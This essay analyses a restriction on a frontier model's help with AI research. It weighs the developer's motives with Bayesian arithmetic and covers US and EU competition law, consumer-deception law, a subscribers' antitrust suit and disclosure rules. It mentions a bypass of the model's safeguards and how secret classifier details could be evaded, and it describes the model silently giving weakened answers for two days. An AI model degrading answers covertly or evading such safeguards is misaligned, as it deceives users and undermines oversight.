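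| Scope | The examples cover a few kinds of frontier engineering | Anthropic relied partly on its ban on competing models, and it treats careful and careless rivals alike |
| Rivals with good safeguards | No agreed standard exists for a safe AI developer | Biologists and security specialists can apply for access, but AI developers have no such programme |
| Consistency | Since June, users have seen the fallback, as they do in biology and cybersecurity | At launch, this limit was secret and the others were visible |
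| Cost | Anthropic lost some sales and angered customers | The limit affected a tiny share of traffic, and flagged users can still pay for another Claude model |
| Timing | Anthropic stated its concern in February 2026, before its stock-market filing and the launch | Anthropic was already refusing rivals in 2025, and it filed for the listing just over a week before launch |

Anthropic has some rules for its own internal use of its models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a review of Model 2 before general use inside the company, including a trial in places with better controls. Anthropic also lists measures to complete by the time its models reach the threshold for automated R&D, such as stronger security and logs of all critical AI development. These measures make internal research easier to monitor without limiting its speed.

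Anthropic's leaders have asked for more than that. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says its chief executive signed a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools could slow Anthropic too. Signing has little effect on the company until a government acts, and the leading company might like a limit that kept every company in its current position. Still, a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would have little reason to invite limits on itself.

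The automated R&D threshold can look like strong evidence against Anthropic. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz noticed a tension in Anthropic considering the model good enough at AI research to keep that help from rivals, but not good enough to cross the company's own danger threshold. He thought the explanation might be missing something.

Anthropic's early limit on help with AI research looks less suspicious when compared with its limit on biology. Anthropic restricted advanced biology even though it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, and competition is not the obvious reason for that restriction. But Mythos 5 seemed closer to the biology threshold. Anthropic called that judgement much less clear than for earlier models, while it found Mythos 5 not close to replacing its researchers. The company also planned trusted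 access for biologists from the start. METR had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it, which supports an early limit on AI research.

Anthropic's next steps fit neither motive well. In July it released Opus 5 without the limit, although it rated the model as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI R&D. In August it reported that the threshold was still unmet, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic brought the limit back in September on a new Opus model, the same month it again found its latest Mythos model below the threshold. A safety rule that followed the measurements would probably have covered Opus 5, and so would a rule meant to deny rivals the best help. Perhaps Anthropic had no sufficiently accurate classifier ready for Opus 5, or didn't want to annoy customers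 again, but it has not published its reasons.

Anthropic's reliance on its contractual ban on competing models is suspicious, because its reasons for restricting help with biology don't depend on whether the biologist is a competitor. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic mentioned the ban to show customers that the safeguard blocked nothing they had been allowed to do.

Stratechery reads the original policy less favourably, inferring that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. A company could hold that view entirely for safety reasons and still fail two of the tests, because it would exempt itself and turn away every rival, however careful. A regulator might object to such a rule even if the motive were sincere, because it would let one company decide who may compete with it.

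The direct cost to Anthropic was small. The estimated 0.03 percent of traffic comes to about $30 of every $100,000 in sales, if flagged requests are of average size. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models at launch, so Anthropic gives up $15 if an Opus model answers those requests instead. The visible classifier may flag more requests, and customers who leave in anger cost more than the flagged requests. Even so, this costs Anthropic much less than the biology filter, which makes Fable unsuitable for a whole profession.

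The evidence from timing is mixed. Goldman reported that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock-market listing just over a week before the launch. The filing can't have prompted a concern that Anthropic had already published in February, although companies prepare for a listing well in advance. Anthropic's rivalry with other developers predates both the filing and the February statement, as it cut off Windsurf in June 2025, eight months before the statement.

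The February statement was also less specific than the safeguard, because it did not mention customers who use Claude for their own AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the August Risk Report does mention them, but it came two months after Anthropic began restricting them. The February report also calls Anthropic's position at the frontier a "hard-won, hard-to-replicate opportunity" to do good, so the same document already contained both the safety concern and the interest in staying ahead.

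### Putting numbers on the evidence

A regulator can use Bayes' rule to work out how far such evidence should change its view. Suppose it starts out thinking Anthropic was equally likely to have acted for safety or to hold back rivals. It then guesses how likely each of two facts would be under each motive.

Anthropic exempted its own staff. The regulator guesses that a company acting for safety would do this 60 percent of the time, because it trusts its own safeguards, and a company acting for profit 95 percent of the time. Anthropic also has no scheme to admit careful rivals. Here the guesses are 30 percent for safety and 60 percent for profit, since a profit-seeking company might set up a scheme for the sake of appearances. Multiplying the prior chance by both likelihoods gives

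safety: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09

profit: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.285

The chance of a safety motive is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.285), or 24 percent. Other reasonable inputs give very different answers.

| Change to the example | Chance of a safety motive |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| The regulator starts out 80% confident of a safety motive | 56% |
| The regulator starts out 20% confident of a safety motive | 7% |
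| The lack of a scheme for rivals adds no information | 39% |
| The February statement counts too, as three times likelier under a safety motive | 49% |

The calculation assumes that, for a given motive, exempting staff and refusing all rivals are independent, but they may not be. A company that sincerely believes only it can be trusted would do both for the same reason, so a regulator who learns of the exemption should expect the refusal from a sincere company too. If the refusal is then as likely under a safety motive as under a profit motive, it doesn't help tell them apart, and the answer based on the exemption alone is 39 percent.

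The example also assumes that Anthropic had only one of the two motives. Suppose instead that the regulator starts with a 25 percent chance that the motive was safety alone, 25 percent that it was profit alone and 50 percent that it was both. Suppose also that a company with both motives would exempt its staff 90 percent of the time and leave out a scheme for rivals 50 percent of the time. Learning that Anthropic did both things then lowers the chance that safety played some part from 75 percent to about 65, and raises the chance that profit did from 75 percent to about 89. The two facts seemed to make a safety motive unlikely, but under these assumptions they are mostly evidence that safety wasn't the only motive.

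The motive could also be something else, such as national security. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review speculated that Anthropic may have trained Fable 5 on internal documents, so the model could reveal trade secrets when it helps with AI research. Protecting those secrets would be a commercial motive, but a different one from slowing rivals down.

A regulator could use the arithmetic to find out which guess matters most in a disagreement, but putting the 24 percent in a legal finding would be a mistake.

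### Ball's argument about trust

Dean Ball objected that the original policy lent support to people who call AI safety an excuse for monopoly. His objection applies even if Anthropic's motive was pure. Outsiders can't verify most of what a developer says about danger, so if a rule seems to serve the company, they may discount its next warning, even one about biology. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said the reaction was reviving the coalition against SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety that the governor vetoed in 2024.

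Jeremy Howard objects that Anthropic lets itself do what it stops others from doing. This objection applies to the visible version too, so Anthropic didn't resolve it by ending the secrecy within two days. A defender could still argue that the secrecy caused most of the harm, and Ball himself seems to accept part of this argument. Mowshowitz reports agreeing with him that Anthropic quickly did the right thing, and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary.

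Anthropic's defenders can also say that a rule isn't wrong just because people misread it. If companies avoided every safety measure that also helped them commercially, they would give up many good ones, including protection against theft of their models. But when two versions of a rule protect the public equally well, Ball's point gives a company reason to choose the one that looks less self-serving. In June, Anthropic chose the one that looked more self-serving and announced it on page 13.

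### Provos's argument about incumbents

In *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, the security researcher Niels Provos (2026) criticizes a different Anthropic policy, its proposal for a federal law on advanced AI. The law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those developers would have to undergo outside evaluation and report regularly, and courts could fine them or pause their releases.

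Provos argues that a safety programme becomes a moat, or lasting protection from rivals, when the law requires every competitor to have one. Anthropic already pays for evaluators, lawyers and safety teams. Under the proposal, challengers would have to build the same kind of programme before they could release a model. A startup below the limits would be exempt until it grew into a serious competitor, but the research test could apply to a company with no revenue. Provos thinks the limits could later extend to cheap open-weight models, such as GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. For every million tokens, Z.ai's prices are $1.40 for input and $4.40 for output, while Anthropic charges $10 and $50 for Fable 5.

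He also accuses Anthropic of changing its account of the danger to suit its argument. In the spring, Anthropic presented Mythos Preview's hacking ability as a turning point. After the government suspended Fable 5 over a bypass of its safeguards, Anthropic emphasised that weaker models could reproduce the reported findings. The two statements are compatible, because a powerful model can also find the minor flaws that weaker models do. But Anthropic did change which evidence it emphasised once the danger became an argument against its own product.

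The proposal would apply to Anthropic too, and a court could pause its releases as well as a rival's. A company that only wanted protection from competitors could ask for a rule that carried less risk for itself. Provos would reply that Anthropic has already paid much of the cost. That is plausible, and fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. If compliance cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget and 0.2 percent of a $10 billion one. But 2 percent is unlikely to keep a company of that size out of the market. Delays and court orders would be a larger burden.

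A rule can protect incumbents and still be worth having. Yandle observes that when consumer groups support cautious approval of new medicines, they help big drug companies, because their existing products face less competition. Few people would conclude that medicines should go untested. Provos accepts the case for precaution in biology, but would put the binding rules at the point where advice turns into physical harm, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The closest equivalent for AI research is probably controlling access to large numbers of chips. On that reasoning, a regulator worried about dangerous training runs should restrict access to chips before it restricts what an assistant may explain.

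Companies can also bend policy in their own favor by opposing safety rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, use the term regulatory capture for industry turning regulation towards private benefit at the public's expense. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in AI and found that the most common justifications included "Regulation stifles innovation" and complaints about red tape. So a regulator should be as suspicious of companies that oppose a safety rule as of those that propose it.

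Provos's argument is weaker against the Fable 5 safeguard, because Anthropic can't use a classifier to stop a rival from releasing a model or buying help elsewhere. The argument would be stronger if a law required every supplier to refuse the same requests. Established developers could then rely on their own internal models, while a newcomer would have no supplier.

### Judging effects instead of motives

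Rivals lose the same help whether Anthropic acted out of safety concerns or commercial interest. The R Street Institute makes this point about regulation in general, arguing that even sincere alliances tend to produce rules that burden small companies and newcomers most. A regulator can also measure some effects, such as how many university groups the classifier flags and how much worse the fallback is at their work. Motives are harder to establish, and a company that knows the tests can prepare for them. It could set up an access scheme that admits almost nobody, or restrict internal work it had no plans to do.

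But the most important effect is the hardest to measure. Nobody can observe an accident that a rival avoided because it was slowed down, and estimates of the delay depend on assumptions about what the rival would have used instead. A regulator that counted only measurable effects would include the harm to customers and competitors but leave out most of the possible benefit, so it would reject many precautions against rare disasters.

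A company's motive helps predict how it will use the discretion a rule leaves it, so motive matters less when the rule leaves less discretion. Anthropic decides what its classifier restricts, how fast to correct mistakes and when the limit ends. If tests showed that the restricted help made little difference, a company concerned about the danger would be more likely to narrow the limit than one concerned about its lead, which would find reasons to keep it.

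It therefore makes sense for a regulator to begin with effects, and look into motive where the effects are uncertain and the company can change the rule by itself. For both, it would need records that outsiders can't see:

- **Proposals and drafts from before the launch**, including the alternatives that Anthropic rejected and its reasons for not offering trusted access.
- **Forecasts of the effect on rivals.** An estimate of how long the limit would delay dangerous models would support the safety explanation. An estimate of the sales it would protect would support the commercial one.
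- **Instructions for the classifier**, with the examples used to train it. These would show whether Anthropic defined the restricted work by technical danger or by who was likely to ask.
- **Records of flagged requests**, sorted by type of customer, with the error rate for each and the result of any complaint.
- **Rules and logs for internal use**, so that the regulator can check what happens when Anthropic's own engineers make the same requests.
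- **The decisions on later models**, above all why Opus 5 had no limit and Opus 5.5 did.
- **Board papers and drafts for investors** that mention the safeguard, which could show how Anthropic described its value to people who wanted a return.

The Guardian's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) criticizes AI companies for keeping such safety trade-offs as "tightly held secrets" and argues for making them public. Publishing everything would help people evade the classifier and might give rivals technical details Anthropic wants to withhold. A regulator could avoid most of that harm by reading the records in confidence and publishing its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, though Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

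Records can be misleading too, because employees who expect a regulator to read their messages will write more carefully. Messages from before the protests of June 2026 are therefore better evidence than explanations written afterwards. A regulator could also check whether Anthropic estimated how much the limit would slow less careful developers. If it never did, it had no way of knowing whether the safeguard served its stated purpose.

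## What do competition and consumer law allow?

Even with those records, a regulator could act only if Anthropic had broken a law. Competition law usually lets a company acting alone refuse help, but it is much stricter when several companies agree to refuse help or to slow down. Anthropic adopted the Fable 5 limit alone, so the stricter rules matter mainly for the shared slowdown that developers began discussing in the autumn. Consumer protection law applies if a company misleads customers about what they are buying.

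### Refusing alone in the United States

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids a company to monopolise a market. A plaintiff must show that the company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals rather than by selling something better. Companies can generally choose their customers. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court found nothing illegal in a soap maker's refusal to supply shops that undercut its suggested prices, but it limited this freedom to companies with no purpose of creating or maintaining a monopoly.

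*Aspen Skiing* (1985) shows when refusing to deal with a competitor can be illegal. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because the jury could infer that it was giving up sales to hurt a competitor and had no efficiency reason to do so.

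In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of liability. A telecommunications law required Verizon to open its network to competitors, and a customer of one competitor complained that Verizon was deliberately mishandling competitors' orders. The Court rejected the antitrust claim, partly because Verizon had never sold this access voluntarily. It also feared that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms.

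A laboratory suing Anthropic could cite *Aspen Skiing* because Anthropic sells Claude to the public but withholds some help even from customers who pay full price. But Anthropic had banned the use of Claude to build competing models a year before it launched Fable 5, so the laboratory could hardly claim that Anthropic ended a partnership. Withholding this help also loses Anthropic very little revenue, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic is sacrificing profit to harm rivals.

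The laboratory would probably lose anyway, because it couldn't prove monopoly power. In the *Alcoa* case (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90 percent of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64 percent was doubtful, and that 33 percent was certainly too little. Anthropic had 40 percent of business spending on model access at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8, according to figures in Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. American agencies measure concentration by squaring the market shares and adding them up:

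40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 2,834.

Under the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. High concentration doesn't make the largest company a monopolist, and OpenAI had held half of this market two years earlier. Ramzanali and Rajan argue that a series of short-lived leaders could be as harmful as one lasting monopoly, because small head starts compound quickly. A court might accept that economic argument and still find that a company with 40 percent of the market lacks monopoly power.

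If Anthropic did have a monopoly, it would need to justify the restriction. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted only reasons that were procompetitive and not a pretext, such as making a product more efficient or more attractive. Slowing down a rival whose next model might be dangerous doesn't fit that description well, because any benefit to the public would come from reduced competition. Evidence of motive would also matter, since a judge who found the safety reason to be a pretext would reject it.

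Brookings concludes that American antitrust law offers cut-off customers little hope, because even a monopolist's refusal to deal with a competitor isn't necessarily illegal.

### Refusing alone in the European Union

The EU's rules apply to companies with less market power. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The Court of Justice presumes dominance at a market share of 50 percent, and the European Commission said in 2008 that dominance was unlikely below 40 percent. Anthropic's share of business spending is right at 40 percent, but its share in Europe may differ, and strong competitors count against dominance.

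For a long time the leading case on refusals was *Bronner* (1998). The publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a much larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court said that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no real or potential substitute. The network wasn't indispensable because the small publisher could use the post, shops and kiosks, even though those options were worse. Claude wouldn't be indispensable either, because a laboratory that Anthropic refuses can use a slightly older Claude or a competitor's model.

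The Court relaxed the test in its February 2025 *Android Auto* judgment. Google had declined to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, work with an Italian app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. The Italian competition authority fined Google about €102 million. The Court held that a platform need not be indispensable if the dominant company built it for other companies to use as well. It can be enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers and that the refusal could harm competition.

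Anthropic built its API for outside developers, so a company like Cursor, whose product runs on Claude, could rely on this judgment if Anthropic were dominant. A rival laboratory has a weaker claim, because it wants Claude's help in building its model and doesn't need the finished model to work with Claude. A court could treat denying that help as an ordinary refusal to supply and apply *Bronner*.

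Safety can justify a refusal in Europe, but within limits. In *Android Auto* the Court accepted that a company may refuse access that would compromise the security or integrity of its platform. A distillation campaign through thousands of fake accounts might count as such a threat. The danger that a customer will later build a harmful model is a different kind of risk, because it doesn't threaten the security or integrity of Claude.

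An older case is even less favourable to Anthropic. Hilti, which made nail guns, argued that it had obstructed rival makers of nails because their nails were unsafe. In *Hilti v. Commission* (1991), the EU's lower court replied that it is not a dominant company's job to act on its own initiative to remove products it considers dangerous, since public authorities exist for that purpose. Anthropic could argue, with some force, that no authority yet controls the danger it fears. Critics could answer that Anthropic should then call for such an authority instead of taking on the role itself.

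### Agreeing to refuse or to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, even between companies that have no monopoly, individually or jointly. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published in June, Nicholas Felstead of the Center for Law & AI Risk writes that courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm (Felstead, 2026). But some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", and courts condemn them without considering the reasons.

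An agreement among competitors to pause looks like a limit on output, while an agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to refuse the same engineering requests would look like a boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that only certain boycotts are automatically illegal, typically those by companies with market power or control of something their rivals need. Together, the three companies received 88 percent of what businesses spent on access to models. All three have no-compete clauses, but similar clauses aren't illegal if each company adopted its own independently.

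The legal risk of a pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and others stop work on similar models until the problem is fixed. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract with each other, a court could treat it as illegal per se. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, they have a better defence, but one company's failed test still stops another's work.

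To trust a pause, companies want notice of each other's failures, proof that the others have stopped, and penalties for cheating. These features also make the pause legally dangerous, because a plaintiff's lawyer would argue that they are the terms of an unlawful agreement.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was too dangerous for an industry. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from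 state attorneys general, who aren't bound by federal enforcement decisions.

Other kinds of safety cooperation carry less legal risk. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) lists joint testing, incident reporting and sharing safety methods. A federal law on joint research guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress extend the law to narrow, temporary pauses tied to a specific danger. Another possible model is the 2015 law that lets competitors share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law.

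Legal uncertainty may discourage even lawful cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released, and Felstead suspects fear of regulators may have been the reason. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. By July 2026 the agencies were working on a new version, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

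### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) summarises their argument that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. The plaintiffs seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

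On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver proves the companies understood the legal risk, and that OpenAI's decision not to wait proves intent.

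The plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. According to Stan, the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and it doesn't allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. Huamani (2026) writes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Under their theory, Anthropic's decision to restrict Fable 5 would therefore not violate Section 1.

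The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to limit what they build. A public call for everyone to slow down is not a promise to do so, and an agreement merely to discuss safety would not be enough. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something as a result, which may be difficult because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after the suit. OpenAI did pause some training in September, but a company may lawfully pause for its own reasons. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December, though the court's own records may show other steps.

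### Who wants an exemption?

Amodei asked for permission to talk, a much narrower request than permission to pause. Other requests seem to have gone further. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had also tried to put an AI antitrust exemption into a defence bill.

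The administration was hostile, as the "moat-digging" in Law360's headline suggests. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But a company could sincerely ask for both. Felstead points out that a binding law would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. A company that wanted a slowdown might therefore ask for the law, and for an exemption until it passed.

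In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views on whether a safety slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance how it views a specific plan. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* case, objected to weighing safety against competition at all, and preferred guidance because it is easier to change than a law. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't say how many experts answered, so this isn't a survey of the profession.

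Agency guidance would reassure companies about joint tests and shared incident reports. It would reassure them less about a binding pause, because agencies can promise not to sue but can't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he argues that existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

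### Did Anthropic mislead its customers?

The law on deception matters mainly for Fable 5's first two days, when the safeguard was silent. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if the company said something, or left something out, in a way that is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

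**A misleading omission** is fairly easy to show. Anthropic mentioned only the three visible limits in the launch post, so a reader could reasonably conclude that Fable 5 was answering everything else as well as it could.

Whether a **reasonable customer** would be misled is a harder question, because Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of the system card. The FTC has long held that fine print doesn't correct a misleading impression created by the main message. But when a company aims a product at a particular group, the FTC considers how that group would understand the message. AI engineers read system cards, and they found the passage within hours. A small software company that had read only the launch post would have a stronger complaint than a frontier laboratory.

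Materiality also depends on the customer. The safeguard was meant to affect very little traffic, so most customers would have bought the service anyway if they had known about it, but an AI researcher might not have. Nathan Lambert's statement that he could no longer trust the model in his own field is the kind of evidence the FTC would look for.

Even a prominent notice of the policy might not have been enough, because researchers still couldn't have known which answers to check. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Customers can't avoid a bad answer they have no way to recognise, although two days of such answers may not have caused substantial harm.

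The FTC sued AT&T over a similar practice in 2014. AT&T had slowed the connections of customers with "unlimited" data plans once they used a certain amount of data, and the FTC said it had not adequately disclosed this. AT&T settled for $60 million in 2019. The comparison isn't exact, since AT&T had promised unlimited data and slowed connections for millions of people for years, whereas Anthropic never promised unlimited help with AI research.

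Anthropic's quick reversal would also leave the FTC with little to gain. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of going directly to court to get customers' money back, and a first violation of Section 5 usually carries no fine. Customers can't sue under Section 5 and have to use state law. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports on a California case over how much use Anthropic's more expensive Claude plans offered. The judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading" and let part of the suit go ahead. Plaintiffs don't have to prove anything at that stage, and a suit over silent degradation might well get that far too.

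In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading omissions, which means hiding material information, or giving it unclearly or too late, when that would probably lead an average consumer to make a different decision. A sentence on page 13 is a weak defence if the company had room for it in the launch post. But the directive protects consumers, and most people who build frontier models are buying for a business. A separate directive protects businesses against misleading advertising, but otherwise they would mostly have to rely on national law and their contracts.

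The visible fallback removes most of this problem, because a user who sees that an Opus model has answered can still complain about the policy, but not about being deceived over which model answered.

### Would neutrality rules leave room for safety?

Existing law lets most model developers refuse to serve rivals, so Ramzanali and Rajan propose a new rule that companies selling access to AI models must treat similarly situated customers alike in price, speed, access and quality. The idea comes from net neutrality, which stops internet providers from favouring some websites over others, and from much older duties on telephone companies, railways and inns. Their main example is Windsurf, which lost access to Claude with five days' notice. Under their rule, Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off on the grounds that OpenAI was close to buying it.

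They consider four ways to establish the rule: a law passed by Congress, an FTC regulation, a remedy in an antitrust case, or a voluntary promise by the companies. They prefer a law, because the FTC would face a legal challenge, lawsuits would deal with one developer at a time, and companies have little reason to bind themselves. Brookings supports the same ban on unreasonable discrimination but doesn't expect Congress to pass such a law soon.

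Neither proposal has an explicit exception for the danger that Anthropic describes. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law lets a company refuse foreign adversaries, comply with other laws, guard against fraud and illegal activity, and prevent or respond to security incidents. None of these exceptions covers refusing an American laboratory that wants a faster training run. Under the draft, Anthropic could refuse a Chinese-controlled company and could probably block distillation through fake accounts, but it would need another argument to justify the limit on frontier LLM development.

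The draft bans only "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination, so Anthropic could argue that a developer of frontier models isn't in the same situation as a bank or a hospital, or that the danger makes unequal treatment reasonable. A court might agree. It might instead find that Anthropic is treating the laboratory differently because it is a competitor, which the rule is meant to prevent. Brookings' shorter formula relies on the word "unreasonable" alone. Either rule would leave room for a real safety exception, but judges or an agency would have to define it case by case.

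A broad exception would have the opposite fault, because a company could refuse to serve any rival just by stating a safety concern. The American net neutrality rules of 2015 addressed a similar problem. They let internet providers slow traffic for reasonable network management, but only for technical reasons, not commercial ones. Safety reasons are harder to separate from commercial ones in AI, because engineers can measure network congestion but nobody can yet measure how much danger a particular refusal prevents.

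The proposal is also unclear about internal use. Ramzanali and Rajan write that the principle covers a provider's own uses, but their draft law refers to customers, including customers the provider owns. Anthropic's research staff aren't customers in the ordinary sense. If the law covered them, Anthropic would have to give rivals the same help its staff get or deny it to both. If it didn't, Anthropic could apply the classifier equally to every customer and still keep the best help for itself.

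The draft would have changed the events of June 2026, however a court judged the safety argument, because it would require companies to post their policies on denying service and on quality of service in a public place that is easy to find. Page 13 of a system card would not meet that requirement. The draft would also forbid a provider from using private business information from a customer's app to compete with that app, which is relevant to the suspicion that Anthropic's 30-day records could be commercially valuable.

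### What developers must disclose

California and the EU already require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It sets extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The table lists both laws' duties as adopted.

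| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | A large developer publishes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and sends summaries of its assessments to the state's emergency office | Duties centre on models placed on the EU market; a model kept for purely internal work may fall outside them |
| Safeguards | A published framework describes how the developer reduces catastrophic risk | The developer of a systemic-risk model must assess and reduce the risk, and document this for the EU's AI Office |
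| Limits on customers | A report at release lists generally applicable restrictions on use | Companies that build on the model receive information about its abilities, limits and acceptable uses |
| Error rates of a classifier | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Whether staff may do what customers may not | No specific duty | No specific duty |

California's duty to list restrictions on use is the most relevant to the Fable 5 dispute. Anthropic could argue that it met this duty even with the original safeguard, because the system card described that safeguard. SB 53 doesn't require a notice each time a restriction affects an answer. In Europe, a company that built its product on Fable 5 could argue that Anthropic hadn't properly explained the model's limits, because it didn't say how much worse the weakened answers would be.

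SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company might break that rule by claiming that a purely commercial limit protects against catastrophe. But the law defines catastrophic risk by events such as mass deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic justified its limit mainly by the pace of AI development, so the state would first have to connect that justification to catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

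The public learns least about how developers use their models internally. California's emergency office receives the summaries in confidence, and developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish. A customer whose request the classifier has blocked would not learn how Anthropic assesses the danger of its staff using its strongest models, though an official at the office might.

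## What would an honest restriction require?

Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to publish how often its classifier is wrong, or to say whether its own staff may do the work it denies to customers. A developer that wanted people to believe its safety reasons would have to disclose both voluntarily. A restriction is honest if outsiders can check its purpose, reach and exceptions against the developer's account of them, even if it also makes the developer money.

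### Notice, scope and a stated danger

Anthropic already tells users when its classifier for frontier LLM development moves them to another model. The notice matters for more than one answer because, in the apps, Anthropic keeps the conversation on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifier may then trigger again, since the original request is still in the conversation. A useful notice would therefore name the category and show whether the trigger was in the user's own message, a file or a search result. It need not quote the passage, because doing so would help people evade the classifier.

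Anthropic also says its work on these safeguards includes "factoring in a range of account trust signals". Two people could then send the same request and get answers from different models. That may be sensible, but the developer should disclose it and explain what makes an account trusted. Otherwise a rival can't tell whether its question or its account set off the classifier.

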